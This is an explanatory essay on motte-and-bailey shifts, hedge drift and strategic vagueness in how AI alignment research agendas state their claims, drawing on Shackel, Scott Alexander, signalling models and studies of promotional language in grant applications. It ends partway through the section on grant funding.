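# Motte-and-bailey shifts and strategic vagueness in AI alignment research agendas

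## What is a motte-and-bailey, and what does an alignment agenda claim?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably act as their builders and users intend. Much of their work is organised into agendas, which are research programmes with a stated account of how their results would make advanced AI safer. Critics often complain that an agenda's proponents make an ambitious claim when they want money or staff, but defend only a modest one when somebody objects. This is usually called a motte-and-bailey, after a type of medieval castle. The term implies dishonesty, so it needs a careful definition.

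For example, suppose a research institute works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The institute promises applicants in a job advert that they will build the tools to verify that a superhuman AI has no hidden goals before anyone switches it on. A critic points out that the institute has so far found hidden goals only in small models, and only goals that its own staff had planted. The director replies that the institute has only ever presented interpretability as one useful source of evidence about a model, and asks who could object to that. Hardly anyone could object to this weaker claim, but the following spring the institute repeats its promise about superhuman AI in a new advert.

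### What proponents of an agenda claim

An alignment agenda is often less organised than the word "agenda" suggests. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series from Arb Research, sorts some 800 links into agendas and describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans many papers and organisations. The work in an agenda may share similar methods, similar aims, or just a circle of leaders and collaborators. The review places the "Circuits" work at the AI company Anthropic at the coherent end and "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models' outputs at most AI companies, at the other. The reviewers guess that iterative alignment occupies more than 500 full-time staff, and they describe it as leaderless. Because nobody can speak for such an agenda, nobody can retreat to a weaker claim on its behalf.

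Where there are people who do speak for an agenda, they do it in papers, talks, grant applications and job adverts. All of these count as agenda statements, and most of them mix four kinds of claim:

- what the problem is
- what the method can do
- how much of the problem success would solve
- why the work deserves money, computing power or somebody's career

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, covered all four in a few sentences of a UK government press release about a new research fund, The Alignment Project. The problem was that highly capable systems could act beyond human control. The method was to apply funding, computing resources and several disciplines to it. The case for resources was that alignment is urgent and "under-resourced". On the payoff, Irving wrote that "we hope to increase the chance that transformative AI systems serve humanity", which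 a rise from 50 to 51 per cent would satisfy. Nobody could honestly promise much more for such a fund, because it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round and nobody knows which of them will work.

The claim about how much success would solve needs the most scrutiny, because it is the hardest to check and the easiest to leave vague. The website of the Arb Research survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists core problems of the field and counts the agendas that address each. It counts 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and six for corrigibility, the problem of keeping a capable system willing to accept shutdown or modification. These counts are the reviewers' best guesses about which problems an agenda "would make an impact on if it succeeded", and an impact can be anything from a full solution to a slightly better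 measurement. A reader who takes the 24 agendas for 24 candidate solutions is therefore assuming more than the survey claims.

Some descriptions do state an agenda's limits. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes "pragmatic interpretability" as applying lightweight tools to concrete safety problems "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering". It also gives a theory of change, the steps from a research result to the promised benefit: researchers apply their skills to concrete problems, this yields monitoring and control tools, and the tools help with things like detecting hidden goals. A critic could examine each of these steps.

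### The castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term "motte-and-bailey" to criticize postmodernist writers. *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel 2005) describes a castle with a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by the bailey, an area of land enclosed by a ditch or other barrier. People want to live in the bailey, because the motte is dark and dank. But attackers can rarely take the motte, so when raiders come in strength, the defenders retreat there until the raiders lose patience, and then move back out. In an argument, the bailey is the position the speaker wants but can defend only lightly, and the motte is a more defensible position that the speaker does not much want.

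The simplest version is a single ambiguous sentence, which Shackel calls a Troll's Truism. It can be read as a trivial truth or an exciting falsehood, and the truth makes the falsehood seem plausible. An example is the title of Berger and Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality*, which sounds like a claim about the world, although they explain early on that they mean the social construction of belief.

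A more elaborate version works by redefinition. Michel Foucault made striking statements about truth and power, and also defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaces the word with this definition throughout a passage of Foucault's, which leaves only mundane remarks about institutions. Similarly, if we replace the original promise in the invented job advert with the director's later account, the advert invites applicants to build one useful source of evidence about a model. This version is true but would probably attract fewer applicants.

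Shackel defines a motte-and-bailey doctrine more loosely in some places than in others, and the difference matters for research. In one passage, a theory can qualify simply because it has a dull, defensible core surrounded by exciting, weakly defended ideas. Nearly every young research programme fits that description, as do most philosophical positions while people are still working them out. Elsewhere Shackel is stricter, and makes the doctrine's survival depend on a "systematic vacillation between exploiting the desired territory and retreating to the Motte". This vacillation makes the charge serious, and because people do it in the course of an argument, nobody can identify it from the theory alone.

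The term reached a wide audience through the blogger Scott Alexander. In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, Alexander (2014) describes how someone makes a bold, controversial statement, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, claims to have meant that all along, and returns to the bold statement when the argument is over. In one of Alexander's examples, some people predict a "singularity" with certainty because the word just means a time when technology has become unimaginably different. The rest of the time, they use it for a specific scenario in which machine intelligence improves itself explosively, which needs far more evidence.

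Many people who picked up the term called it a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. Shackel objected to both labels in 2014. A doctrine is a body of propositions, whereas a fallacy is an invalid argument and equivocation means giving the same words different meanings. The doctrine makes fallacies easy to commit, the crudest being "motte, therefore bailey". Alexander described a kind of conduct, which this report calls a motte-and-bailey shift to distinguish it from the doctrine. In a shift, someone uses the ambitious claim when nobody is challenging it, defends only the modest claim when somebody does, and then uses the ambitious claim again.

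### Why winning the modest argument proves so little

The ambitious claim normally implies the modest one, but not vice versa. If the institute's tools can verify that a superhuman AI has no hidden goals, then they also provide some evidence about a model. But the director can show that the tools provide some evidence without giving any good reason to believe the advert.

A little arithmetic shows how much the modest claim is worth to the ambitious one. Write B for the ambitious claim (the bailey) and M for the modest one (the motte). Where B implies M,

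P(B | M) = P(B) / P(M)

Once the modest claim is certain, the probability of the ambitious claim is its old probability divided by the old probability of the modest claim. Suppose an outsider gives the ambitious claim a 10 per cent chance and the modest claim, which nearly everyone already accepts, a 95 per cent chance. Proof of the modest claim then raises the ambitious one to about 10.5 per cent. If the modest claim had been in real doubt, at 40 per cent, proof of it would have raised the ambitious one to 25 per cent. Retreating to a claim that nobody disputed therefore adds almost no support for the agenda's larger promise. Proving a modest claim that was in real doubt adds a good deal more, but still leaves the larger promise far from proven.

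A particular experiment can support the ambitious claim less than the formula suggests. If the tools find the planted goals by a trick that works only on small models, the experiment establishes the modest claim but makes the ambitious one less likely.

In other cases the implication fails altogether, as it does with Foucault. A description of how institutions circulate statements gives no support to a theory of truth, because the two are about different things.

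### Four conditions for a real case

Since the charge is easy to make, it helps to tie it to things that an outsider can observe. A real case of the shift meets four conditions:

1. One speaker, or one organisation, makes both claims.
2. The ambitious claim gains something, such as a grant, a recruit or public attention.
3. The modest claim comes out under challenge, as an account of what the speaker meant.
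4. The ambitious claim later returns unrevised.

The institute meets all of them, and anyone can establish this from the two adverts and the reply to the critic, without knowing what the director was thinking. Whether the director meant to mislead affects how much blame is due, not whether the shift happened.

Requiring a single speaker is stricter than Shackel's own view. In 2014 Shackel argued that people who profess one doctrine are open to the criticism even when some of them advance the bailey and others defend the motte. That is reasonable for a school of thought with a creed. It works badly for an alignment agenda, where membership may be no more than a reviewer's judgement that several papers resemble one another, and it would make people answerable for words they never used. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a similar worry about a public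 statement on superintelligence. The commentator Dean Ball had objected that the statement was a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly over the technology, on which there was no consensus. The post rightly treats the worry as reasonable. But a person who signed the short statement and never asked for the monopoly has not shifted between claims. Other people may have built on the signature, or dropped the statement's caveats when repeating it (known as hedge drift). The post mainly suggests that those who propose a simple statement should be open about the larger aim behind it, which would leave them with no hidden bailey to return to.

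A motte-and-bailey depends mainly on the return to the ambitious claim. A proponent who retreats to the modest claim and stays there has conceded the point, which is what argument is supposed to achieve. One who returns with new evidence for the ambitious claim has done research to support it. The director ran the old advert again without conceding the point or offering new evidence.

### What the conditions rule out

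Plain vagueness is not a motte-and-bailey, because there are no two claims to move between. A group that says only that it wants "AI to go well" has committed itself to nothing, so critics can't force it to retreat to a weaker claim. Vagueness can still be a fault. It is called strategic vagueness when it brings an advantage, whether or not anyone planned it. Loose wording also makes a later shift easier, since the same sentence can be read as either the stronger or the weaker claim. *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* attributes the strength of the motte-and-bailey to the habit of debating "vague clouds of ideas" instead of specific propositions.

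An honest hedge states the limits of an ambitious claim alongside it, before anyone has objected. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes human flourishing as a technical target for AI, states in its section on scope, "We do not claim to provide a full solution". It adds that its approach does not replace work on preventing harm. A critic who later drew out the same admission would learn nothing new. But if a group puts its caveats in a paper and leaves them out of a job advert, the advert still makes the ambitious claim.

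Open revision means replacing a claim with a weaker or different one while saying publicly that it has changed, and why. For example, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recorded an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. According to its published introduction, Nanda had once hoped that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but no longer did, because nobody can know all of a model's thoughts all of the time. Nanda now hopes that picking up 90% of the concepts 90% of the time will help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. This is a large retreat, but it would be a motte-and-bailey only if Nanda's later statements returned to the old hope as though nothing had changed.

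In the remaining case, the critic is at fault. A straw man is a terrible argument that nobody really holds. *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (Alexander, 2014) defines a weak man as a terrible argument that a few unrepresentative people do hold, and that an opponent brings to prominence because it is easy to defeat. For example, a critic might quote a student volunteer's excited post as an alignment agenda's official promise. When the researchers who lead the agenda reply that they claim something much more modest, this looks from outside just like a retreat to the motte, even though they only ever made the modest claim.

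Picking out a weak argument can be fair. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, break the weak man into three steps: selecting the weakest of an opponent's actual arguments, defeating it, and drawing a deeper conclusion about the opponent or the wider case. They find nothing wrong with the first two, since bad arguments can have many adherents and someone has to refute them. They object when the critic uses the victory to close the discussion early or to make the other side look incompetent. So a critic may fairly take apart the student's post, as long as the conclusions are only about the post.

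Aikin and Casey also describe the reverse, which they call the iron man, in which someone rebuilds a poor argument into a better one. This is often just charitable. It becomes a problem when the defender presents the improved version as what the speaker said, because critics who answered the original words then seem to have missed the point. For example, an ally of the institute could say that the advert obviously meant "one useful source of evidence", which would make the critic look careless without the director having to retract anything.

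A friend, probably Robby Bensinger, pointed out to Alexander that the weak man is the reverse of the motte-and-bailey. In a weak man, a critic replaces a strong position with a weak one that is easier to attack, while in a motte-and-bailey, a proponent replaces a weak position with a strong one that is easier to defend. Two people who know both terms can therefore accuse each other indefinitely. Randy Allen Harris, a professor of rhetoric who commented on an early version of Shackel's argument in 2003, thought the castle metaphor encouraged this because it lets a critic portray the other side unfairly and so avoid the real dispute. The two sides can end the deadlock by settling which proposition is in dispute and who asserted it, which in the institute's case means checking two adverts and one letter.

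## How does a strong claim turn into a weak one under criticism?

The invented institute is an easy case because one organisation wrote both adverts and the letter. Real disputes are usually less clear. A strong claim can turn into a weak one in at least five ways, and in two of them nobody changes position.

### A word with two senses

The shortest route needs only one word. Researchers often describe their aims in words that have a demanding sense and an easy one:

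| Word | Strong sense | Weak sense |
|---|---|---|
| "solve" | The problem no longer arises, even in systems far more capable than people | Failures become rarer in today's tests |
| "guarantee" | The system cannot cause serious harm in the real world | A proof shows that the system meets a written specification, under stated assumptions |
| "aligned" | The system shares people's aims, and would keep them if nobody could stop it | The system follows instructions and behaves well in ordinary use |

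Suppose a lab announces "an aligned model", on the evidence that the model refused harmful requests in testing. Readers who worry about superhuman AI will take "aligned" in its strong sense. If one objects, the lab can say it meant the weak sense, without changing the announcement. Shackel calls this kind of statement a Troll's Truism, and notes on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls it a "deepity".

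Sometimes a sympathetic reader supplies the weaker claim. Alex Turner gives an example in *Authors have a responsibility to communicate clearly*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote in a proposal that a system trained by reinforcement learning, which uses numerical rewards, goes on trying to maximise the rewards it expects, even if no rewards ever come once it is in use. Turner thought this was wrong. A friend replied that it was just "sloppy language", and that Bengio's group meant only that the system earns high rewards during training. Turner reports no such reply from the group itself, so the episode is not evidence that they shifted to the weaker claim.

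The friend's reading would also have weakened the proposal. Bengio and colleagues used the claim to argue that a capable system would have good reason to tamper with its own reward, but a system that merely scored well in training might not seek reward at all. A commenter on Turner's essay suggests that a correction is harmless if the new claim supports the conclusion as well as the old one did. In the commenter's example, Alice says that BIC makes only black pens, and Bob answers that there is a packet of blue ones in his desk drawer. The packet turns out to be on the kitchen table, but its existence still disproves Alice's claim.

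Turner objects to the "sloppy language" defence partly because readers act on what they read. As a doctoral student, Turner spent thousands of hours proving theorems about reward-maximising systems, and now considers those theorems "interesting but misguided". Some commenters think Turner asks too much of authors. An essay may be older than the distinction a critic says it blurs. Experts also form beliefs from years of scattered evidence that they can't easily summarise, so they offer a makeshift argument instead. When that argument fails, they drop it and keep the belief, which looks like a retreat even if the scattered evidence was good.

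### Different statements to different audiences

A proponent can also make two clear but different statements to two audiences. The institute could tell a donor that its tools will verify superhuman AI, and tell a journal that the tools found planted goals in small models. The donor and the journal's reviewers each see only one statement, so neither has any reason to object. If donors reward ambition and reviewers reward caution, the statements can diverge without anyone planning it.

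A critic has to compare the statements, which is often impossible because grant applications and meetings with investors are usually private. A critic who wasn't there has to rely on what somebody remembers. A difference in emphasis proves little anyway, since an application should say what the work might achieve if all goes well, and a paper should say what it has achieved so far. The institute should explain the difference if it would be unwilling to repeat to the reviewers what it told the donor.

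Few people defend this practice openly, but one commenter on *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* defends a mild form of it in public campaigning. On television, the commenter would put the message that many well-liked people oppose building superintelligence next to the message that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone. The commenter would not claim that all of those people believe the second message, but usually wouldn't spend airtime explaining that some don't. Both messages are true, but many viewers will wrongly conclude that all of those people believe the second. The commenter argues that the stakes are exceptional and that campaigners must reach people. Another commenter replies that high standards of honesty build more durable trust, but admits that they may limit the audience.

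Omitting the caveat is harder to justify in a grant application than in a television campaign, where viewers are deciding what to think. A donor is paying for a particular result and needs the caveat to judge whether it is worth the price.

### Hedge drift

The strong and weak versions of a claim can also come from different people. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes at length from the essay that describes hedge drift, in which an author adds caveats that make a claim easier to defend but less striking, and the caveats gradually disappear as other people repeat it. Suppose a paper reports that a method found planted goals in three of four small models. The university's press office writes that the method finds hidden goals in AI, and a minister tells parliament that scientists can now read an AI's intentions. When a critic attacks the minister's version, the author truthfully answers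 that the paper never said so.

The claim has become weaker under criticism only because the critic traced it back to its source, and the author has stood by that one original statement throughout.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, made a claim much like the minister's. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, the firm told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that "recent advancements" had "resolved" the problem that nobody can see how AI models reach their conclusions. Neel Nanda responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it. The website accompanies a book that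 argues against building superintelligence, so it isn't neutral, but Casado and Carmack were both on the firm's side.

The firm never said which advancements it meant. Its claim to the President may have dropped the caveats from a careful paper, or it may not have been based on a paper at all. Interpretability researchers can publicly reject exaggerations of their results, as Nanda did here, even when those exaggerations make their field look good.

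The essay on hedge drift suggests that some authors may welcome the loss of their caveats, because other people then spread the ambitious claim while they have to defend only the modest one. This is harder to detect than an ordinary motte-and-bailey shift, since the author never says anything inconsistent. The essay also argues that authors who expect drift, and could easily prevent it, come close to dishonesty if they do nothing. That seems right for an author's own press release, which the author can usually correct before it goes out, but it is too strict for a stranger's summary on social media. Caution also has a drawback, because if careful authors give their papers dull titles, journalists may write about less careful authors' work instead.

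### A group that seems to change its mind

In the fourth case, the members of a group believe different things, so a claim can seem to shift without anyone dropping a caveat. Suppose Ana writes in an online discussion that interpretability will let people verify any AI system. When a critic objects, Ben, who works on the same agenda, answers that interpretability is only one source of evidence. The next day Ana repeats her original claim to somebody else. The critic has heard the strong claim, the weak claim and the strong claim again, as in a real shift, even though Ana never retreated and Ben never made the strong claim. Writers on LessWrong call this a "mob and bailey".

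The problem gets worse when more people are involved. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes a hypothetical argument among twelve people on a social network. Three hold an ambitious claim, four hold a modest one, three hold something close to the ambitious claim, and two hold something close to the modest one. Each of the twelve is consistent, so a critic who tells them to stop equivocating is addressing nobody in particular. The post offers no solution, since nobody can make the twelve agree.

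Fast growth makes the strong version of a movement's claims more prominent. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* describes this in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. According to the post, its leaders mostly hold a balanced view of how much people should sacrifice, but newcomers take time to reach it. Most members of a fast-growing movement are newcomers, so outsiders mainly hear the cruder view. An alignment agenda that attracts many students could have the same problem, however careful its founders are.

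A critic can't always look up what AI safety researchers as a group believe. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used interviews with 17 experts to learn which views in the field are consensus, contested or fringe. It didn't rely on the literature because many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

None of this excuses an organisation that has a director and an official position, so the institute can't blame its advert on Ana. An informal group can also deliberately exploit the confusion. The post about the twelve people ends with a mock exercise in which the reader designs a pair of claims for a favourite cause and makes sure that believers in each gather in the same places. A leader who did this would never have to contradict believers in either claim.

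### From "this will work" to "this is worth funding"

In the fifth route, the claim changes from a forecast to a recommendation. A researcher says that an agenda will make superhuman AI safe, and a critic explains why it probably won't. The researcher answers that the work is still worth funding, because even a failed attempt would produce useful tools. This sounds much more modest, but whether it is depends on how much funding the work needs and how useful the tools would be.

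Suppose that full success would be worth 1,000 units of benefit and that the agenda costs 8. Whether or not it succeeds, it has a 60 per cent chance of yielding a by-product worth 5, such as a better debugging tool. On average the by-product is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, which doesn't cover the cost. If p is the probability of full success, the expected net benefit is

1,000p + 3 − 8 = 1,000p − 5

This is positive only if p is above 0.005, so a researcher who retreats to "worth funding" still needs an argument that the ambitious claim has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being true. A critic who asks for that argument is addressing a claim the researcher still relies on.

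Few people can tell the threshold of 0.5 per cent from 0.05 per cent by intuition, but at 0.05 per cent the expected loss is 4.5 units. The threshold also depends on the other figures. If "success" means solving a tenth of the problem, and is worth only 100, then p must be above 5 per cent. If the same money would buy a different project with a net benefit of 10, the agenda is better only when p is above 1.5 per cent. A vague account of what success would achieve therefore makes the modest claim just as hard to check as the ambitious one.

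The by-product could justify the cost by itself if it were worth more than about 13.3 units, since 0.6 × 13.3 is about 8. The researcher could then apply for money to build debugging tools and leave superhuman AI out of the application.

A better reply for proponents of a young agenda is to ask for less money. Suppose p is 0.3 per cent, too low to justify spending 8 on the full programme. A pilot study would cost an extra 1. It is certain to succeed if the agenda would work, and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding if it wouldn't. A successful pilot would raise p to about 2.9 per cent, and the full programme would then have an expected net benefit of about 24. The chance of a successful pilot is about 10 per cent, so the option to continue is worth about 2.5, which is more than the pilot costs. On these figures, a pilot is worth funding whenever p is above about 0.15 per cent. The case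 for a pilot still depends on the ambitious claim, but it holds at much lower values of p than the case for funding the full programme outright.

The same question applies to guaranteed safe AI, a family of agendas for checking an AI's outputs against a safety specification, because its parts could be useful even if researchers never achieved the full guarantee.

### The critic's burden

On every route the critic ends up with several claims to answer instead of one. Suppose that a statement has four readings, and that the critic has an independent 80 per cent chance of refuting each. The chance of refuting all four is

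0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The critic has a strong case against each of the four readings, but at least one will probably survive, and the proponent can then say that it was the intended one. To have an 80 per cent chance of refuting all four, the critic would need about a 95 per cent chance of refuting each.

Treating the readings as independent is a simplification. Often they run from strong to weak, and each implies the next. Refuting the weakest would then refute them all, but the weakest is also the most likely to be true. A critic might have a 90 per cent chance of refuting "our tools will verify superhuman AI" but only a 5 per cent chance of refuting "our tools provide some evidence", so the chance of refuting both is 5 per cent. Whether or not the readings are independent, having more of them adds no evidence for the statement.

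Boudry (2011) explains in *Here be Dragons* that a good horoscope has "multiple endpoints", meaning it allows a specific reading as well as several broad or metaphorical ones. People are impressed if the specific reading comes true and can fall back on a broad one if it doesn't, so the prediction never seems to fail. A promise to "help the world prepare for advanced AI" also has multiple endpoints, because its author could count either a breakthrough or a well-attended workshop as success.

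### Where the comparison with pseudoscience is unfair

Boudry's chapter on this subject grew out of a 2011 paper with the philosopher Johan Braeckman about how implausible beliefs survive criticism. They distinguish two kinds of protection. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to shield a belief system, while an epistemic defence mechanism is a part of the system itself that deflects evidence. Boudry admits that the two are often hard to tell apart, because an excuse that defenders repeat for long enough can become part of the theory.

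The item in their list most similar to a motte-and-bailey shift is the deflationary revision, in which somebody waters down an exciting theory after it runs into trouble. Freud traced all neuroses to repressed "libido", which he clearly meant sexually, and he mocked colleagues who softened the idea. The war neuroses of the First World War were hard to explain this way, so he broadened libido to include a general self-love. Boudry also cites the intelligent design advocate Michael Behe, who argues that evolution could not have produced biological systems that stop working when they lose a part. Critics answer that evolution can take indirect routes and reuse parts that once did something else. Behe then defends only the observation that such systems exist, and afterwards treats their existence as a problem for evolution again.

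The philosopher André Kukla calls the retreat from a strong claim to a weak one a "reverse switcheroo". In a plain "switcheroo", somebody argues for a weak claim and then pretends to have established a strong one. Kukla points out that a person who alternates between the two moves can hold an indefensible position forever.

An alignment lab uses an immunizing strategy if it answers every objection by saying that its critics haven't seen its unpublished results. A theory that predicts trouble only in systems more capable than any yet built has a defence mechanism, since no test on today's systems can refute it. But such a theory may still be true, and its proponents may have adopted it for good reasons. When a claim is hard to refute because evidence is missing, that doesn't show that anyone is avoiding the evidence.

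Philosophers of science have long accepted that rescuing a theory can be legitimate. Boudry follows Imre Lakatos, who held that every research programme surrounds its core claims with a "protective belt" of secondary assumptions, which scientists adjust when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. An assumption that nobody can test at first may also become testable as instruments and methods improve. So an interpretability team does nothing wrong by blaming a failed experiment on its model's small size if it then tries a larger one.

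A young agenda also differs from Freud's theory because it is partly a plan, whereas Freud was describing how minds already work. People reasonably change plans when they learn more. Even research that sets out to explain one thing may end up explaining another. In *The Problem of Explaining Shifting Targets*, Colaço asks when this is a problem, without assuming that it always is. Nanda also openly changed his target when he retreated from full reverse-engineering.

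Boudry doesn't think that defensive moves require conscious planning, even in pseudoscience. The belief system can supply the excuses, and its believers may be sincere, so critics who borrow the comparison should be slow to allege deceit. But a research agenda can't be excused indefinitely for being new. Boudry notes that amendments to a failing theory can look respectable at an early stage, and that there is often no clear point at which they become evasions. Lakatos's standard helps here because it depends on what a revision leads to. If a team narrows its claim from all models to small ones, and then publishes a test that the narrower claim could fail, it has made progress even if the claim fails. If the narrower claim appears only in replies to critics and nobody ever tests it, the revision has only protected the agenda.

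## Do funding and recruiting reward ambitious or vague claims?

Grant applications with more promotional words win funding more often at the few funders where researchers have checked, but nobody has yet shown that the words are the reason. There is less evidence on vague claims, and it comes mainly from economic theory and a laboratory experiment. It suggests that a proponent who needs money has reason to be vague even when donors are suspicious, and that vagueness helps most when they aren't suspicious enough.

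### Why the most favourable claim is the least precise

Suppose the quality of the institute's project is a number between 0 and 1. The director knows the number, but a donor considers every value equally likely and will give an amount that matches their own best estimate. The director wants the donor to overestimate the quality by 0.05. If the quality is 0.40, the director wants the donor to believe it is 0.45.

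The director can't achieve this by announcing a number. If the donor believed it, the director would add 0.05 every time. The donor would soon learn to subtract it, the director would add more, and the number would stop meaning anything. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the director can still convey something, namely which of several ranges the quality falls in. If the bias is 0.05, and both sides mind an error in proportion to its square, there can be at most three ranges:

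| Message | Quality of the project | Donor's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Early-stage" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Worth a look" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Promising" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The donor's estimate is the midpoint of the range. The ranges meet where the director is indifferent between the two descriptions. For example, a project of quality 0.467 is on the boundary between "worth a look" and "promising", and the director would like the donor to believe its quality is 0.517. "Worth a look" produces an estimate 0.217 below that and "promising" produces one 0.217 above it, so neither is better for the director. Of the two, the director prefers "promising" for any better project and "worth a look" for any worse one.

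This balance holds at every boundary only if each range is 0.2 (four times the bias) longer than the one below it. Four ranges would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, but only 1 is available. Three ranges need at least 0.6, and sharing the remaining 0.4 equally among them makes the lowest one 0.133 long.

The most favourable message is therefore the least precise, since "promising" covers more than half of all possible projects. The director never lies, though, because every project called promising is in the top range. The donor does not overpay on average either, although projects of quality 0.5 get more than they deserve, while projects of quality 0.95 get less. The best projects lose the most, so their directors have the strongest reason to offer evidence that a donor can check. The model covers only "cheap talk", meaning claims that are free to make and that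 nobody can verify.

A larger bias allows fewer messages. There can be up to seven ranges if the bias is 0.01, two if it is 0.1, and only one if it is 0.25 or more, in which case the donor learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel also found that, before the director knows how good the project is, both sides would choose the most detailed set of messages available. This kind of vagueness hurts both of them, and a donor who understands the situation doesn't reward it.

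The model also assumes that the director doesn't want the donor's estimate to be as high as possible. A director might avoid overstating a project's promise because a donor who expects too much will cancel the grant after the first disappointing year. A director who wanted only the largest possible grant would call every project promising, so the donor would have no reason to listen.

### Speaking to two audiences

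Most agendas have to convince more than one audience. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when a speaker is more believable when addressing both audiences together than when addressing each in private. Their model has two possible states of the world, and each audience chooses between two actions based on which state it believes is true.

Suppose the institute is either mainly a product business, which an investor would fund, or mainly a research group, which a charitable donor would fund. Money from the matching backer is worth 10 to the institute, and money from the other is worth only 6 because it comes with awkward conditions. If the institute spoke to each backer privately, it would tell both what they hoped to hear and collect 16. Both backers can foresee this, so neither should believe what they hear in private. But if both hear the same statement,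 only one will fund the institute, so it does better by telling the truth and getting 10 than by lying and getting 6.

Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It works because the institute would like to mislead the two audiences in opposite directions, and because it gains more overall by telling the truth, whichever kind of organisation it is. If the investor's money were worth 10 and the donor's 6 in both cases, the institute would always claim to be a product business, and its public statement would be as uninformative as its private ones.

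An institute may have reason to be honest with only one of its audiences. It may be honest with a journal's reviewers, because it needs their trust, but exaggerate to a donor in private. When it addresses both together, it will be honest if the reviewers' trust matters more to it than the donor's money. If the money matters more, it may mislead the reviewers too, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Their example is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the candidate will read it. Similarly, a director might admit to a donor in private that a project is failing, hoping to get help, but deny it in public for fear of losing recruits. Publishing every grant application could therefore make some applications less honest.

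Goltsman and Pavlov (2008) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to two listeners in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*. They found that a speaker who cares equally about both and addresses them publicly behaves as if there were one listener and the bias were the average of the two. Suppose the institute wants an investor to overestimate by 0.4 how close its tools are to completion, and wants a donor who supports unfinished work to underestimate it by 0.3. Both biases are too large for any private message to be credible. In public the average is only 0.05, so the institute can again use three informative messages. If it wanted both to overestimate, by 0.4 and 0.3, the average would be 0.35 and its public statements would convey nothing.

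The second case is probably more common for alignment agendas. Donors, recruits and journalists are all more likely to respond to a big promise than to a small one, so making the promise to all of them at once does little to stop an institute from exaggerating. A public promise discourages exaggeration only if the audience also includes somebody who will think less of the institute for it.

### People who prefer vagueness to lying

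The listeners in these models work out what a vague message implies, but real listeners may not. *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010) tested this at Tilburg University with 96 participants, mostly students, who played 21 rounds in changing pairs. In each round one player, the leader, learned whether the value of a joint project was low, middle or high, and then decided whether to contribute. In two of the three versions of the game, the leader also sent the other player, the follower, a message about the value. The follower saw the leader's decision and any message before choosing whether to contribute.

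Both players gained by contributing when the value was high, and neither did when it was low. At the middle value, each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a follower who let the leader contribute alone earned 100 and left the leader with 30. A leader who knew the value was in the middle therefore had a reason to hide it from the follower.

In one version leaders had to name a single value. In another they could also name several values, such as "middle or high", or send a blank message. When the true value was in the middle, they sent these messages:

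| Leader's message | Only exact messages allowed | Vague messages also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and true | 28% | 28% |
| Exact and false | 72% | 32% |
| Vague or blank | – | 40% |

Many leaders evidently disliked lying and chose to be vague when they could. But the same share of leaders told the exact truth in both versions, so vagueness seems to have replaced only lies.

Vague messages should have made followers suspicious, because leaders who knew that the value was high usually said so precisely. When a leader contributed and said "middle or high", the estimated chance that the value was high was only 7 per cent, although few leaders sent this message. Followers still contributed 71 per cent of the time after hearing it, compared with 87 per cent after hearing "high". This difference was not statistically significant, so there was no clear penalty for leaders who were vague.

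A donor could learn from the followers' mistake and ask why an applicant who could have been precise was vague. But the leaders knew the exact value, whereas researchers on a young agenda often don't know how good it is, so their vagueness may honestly reflect doubt. Being misled can also be worse for a donor than it was for the followers, who still did better when they contributed to a middle-value project along with the leader than if nobody had contributed. A donor who believes an empty promise may get nothing.

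### Promotional words in grant applications

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence is about vocabulary. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and related agencies funded between 1985 and 2020. It identified 139 adjectives, such as "novel" and "unprecedented", that writers could usually have deleted or replaced with neutral words without changing the information. The share of abstracts containing at least one of these adjectives rose from 72 per cent in 1985 to 97 per cent in 2020. The study covered only successful applications, so it can't show whether the adjectives helped applicants win funding.

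*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used the same list of words to compare successful grant applications with rejected ones. The sample included 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and, from a single American university, 2,649 to the NIH and 561 to the US National Science Foundation. The analysis adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, age and gender, among other things. At Novo Nordisk, each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 46 per cent higher odds of funding, and the American applications showed a similar pattern.

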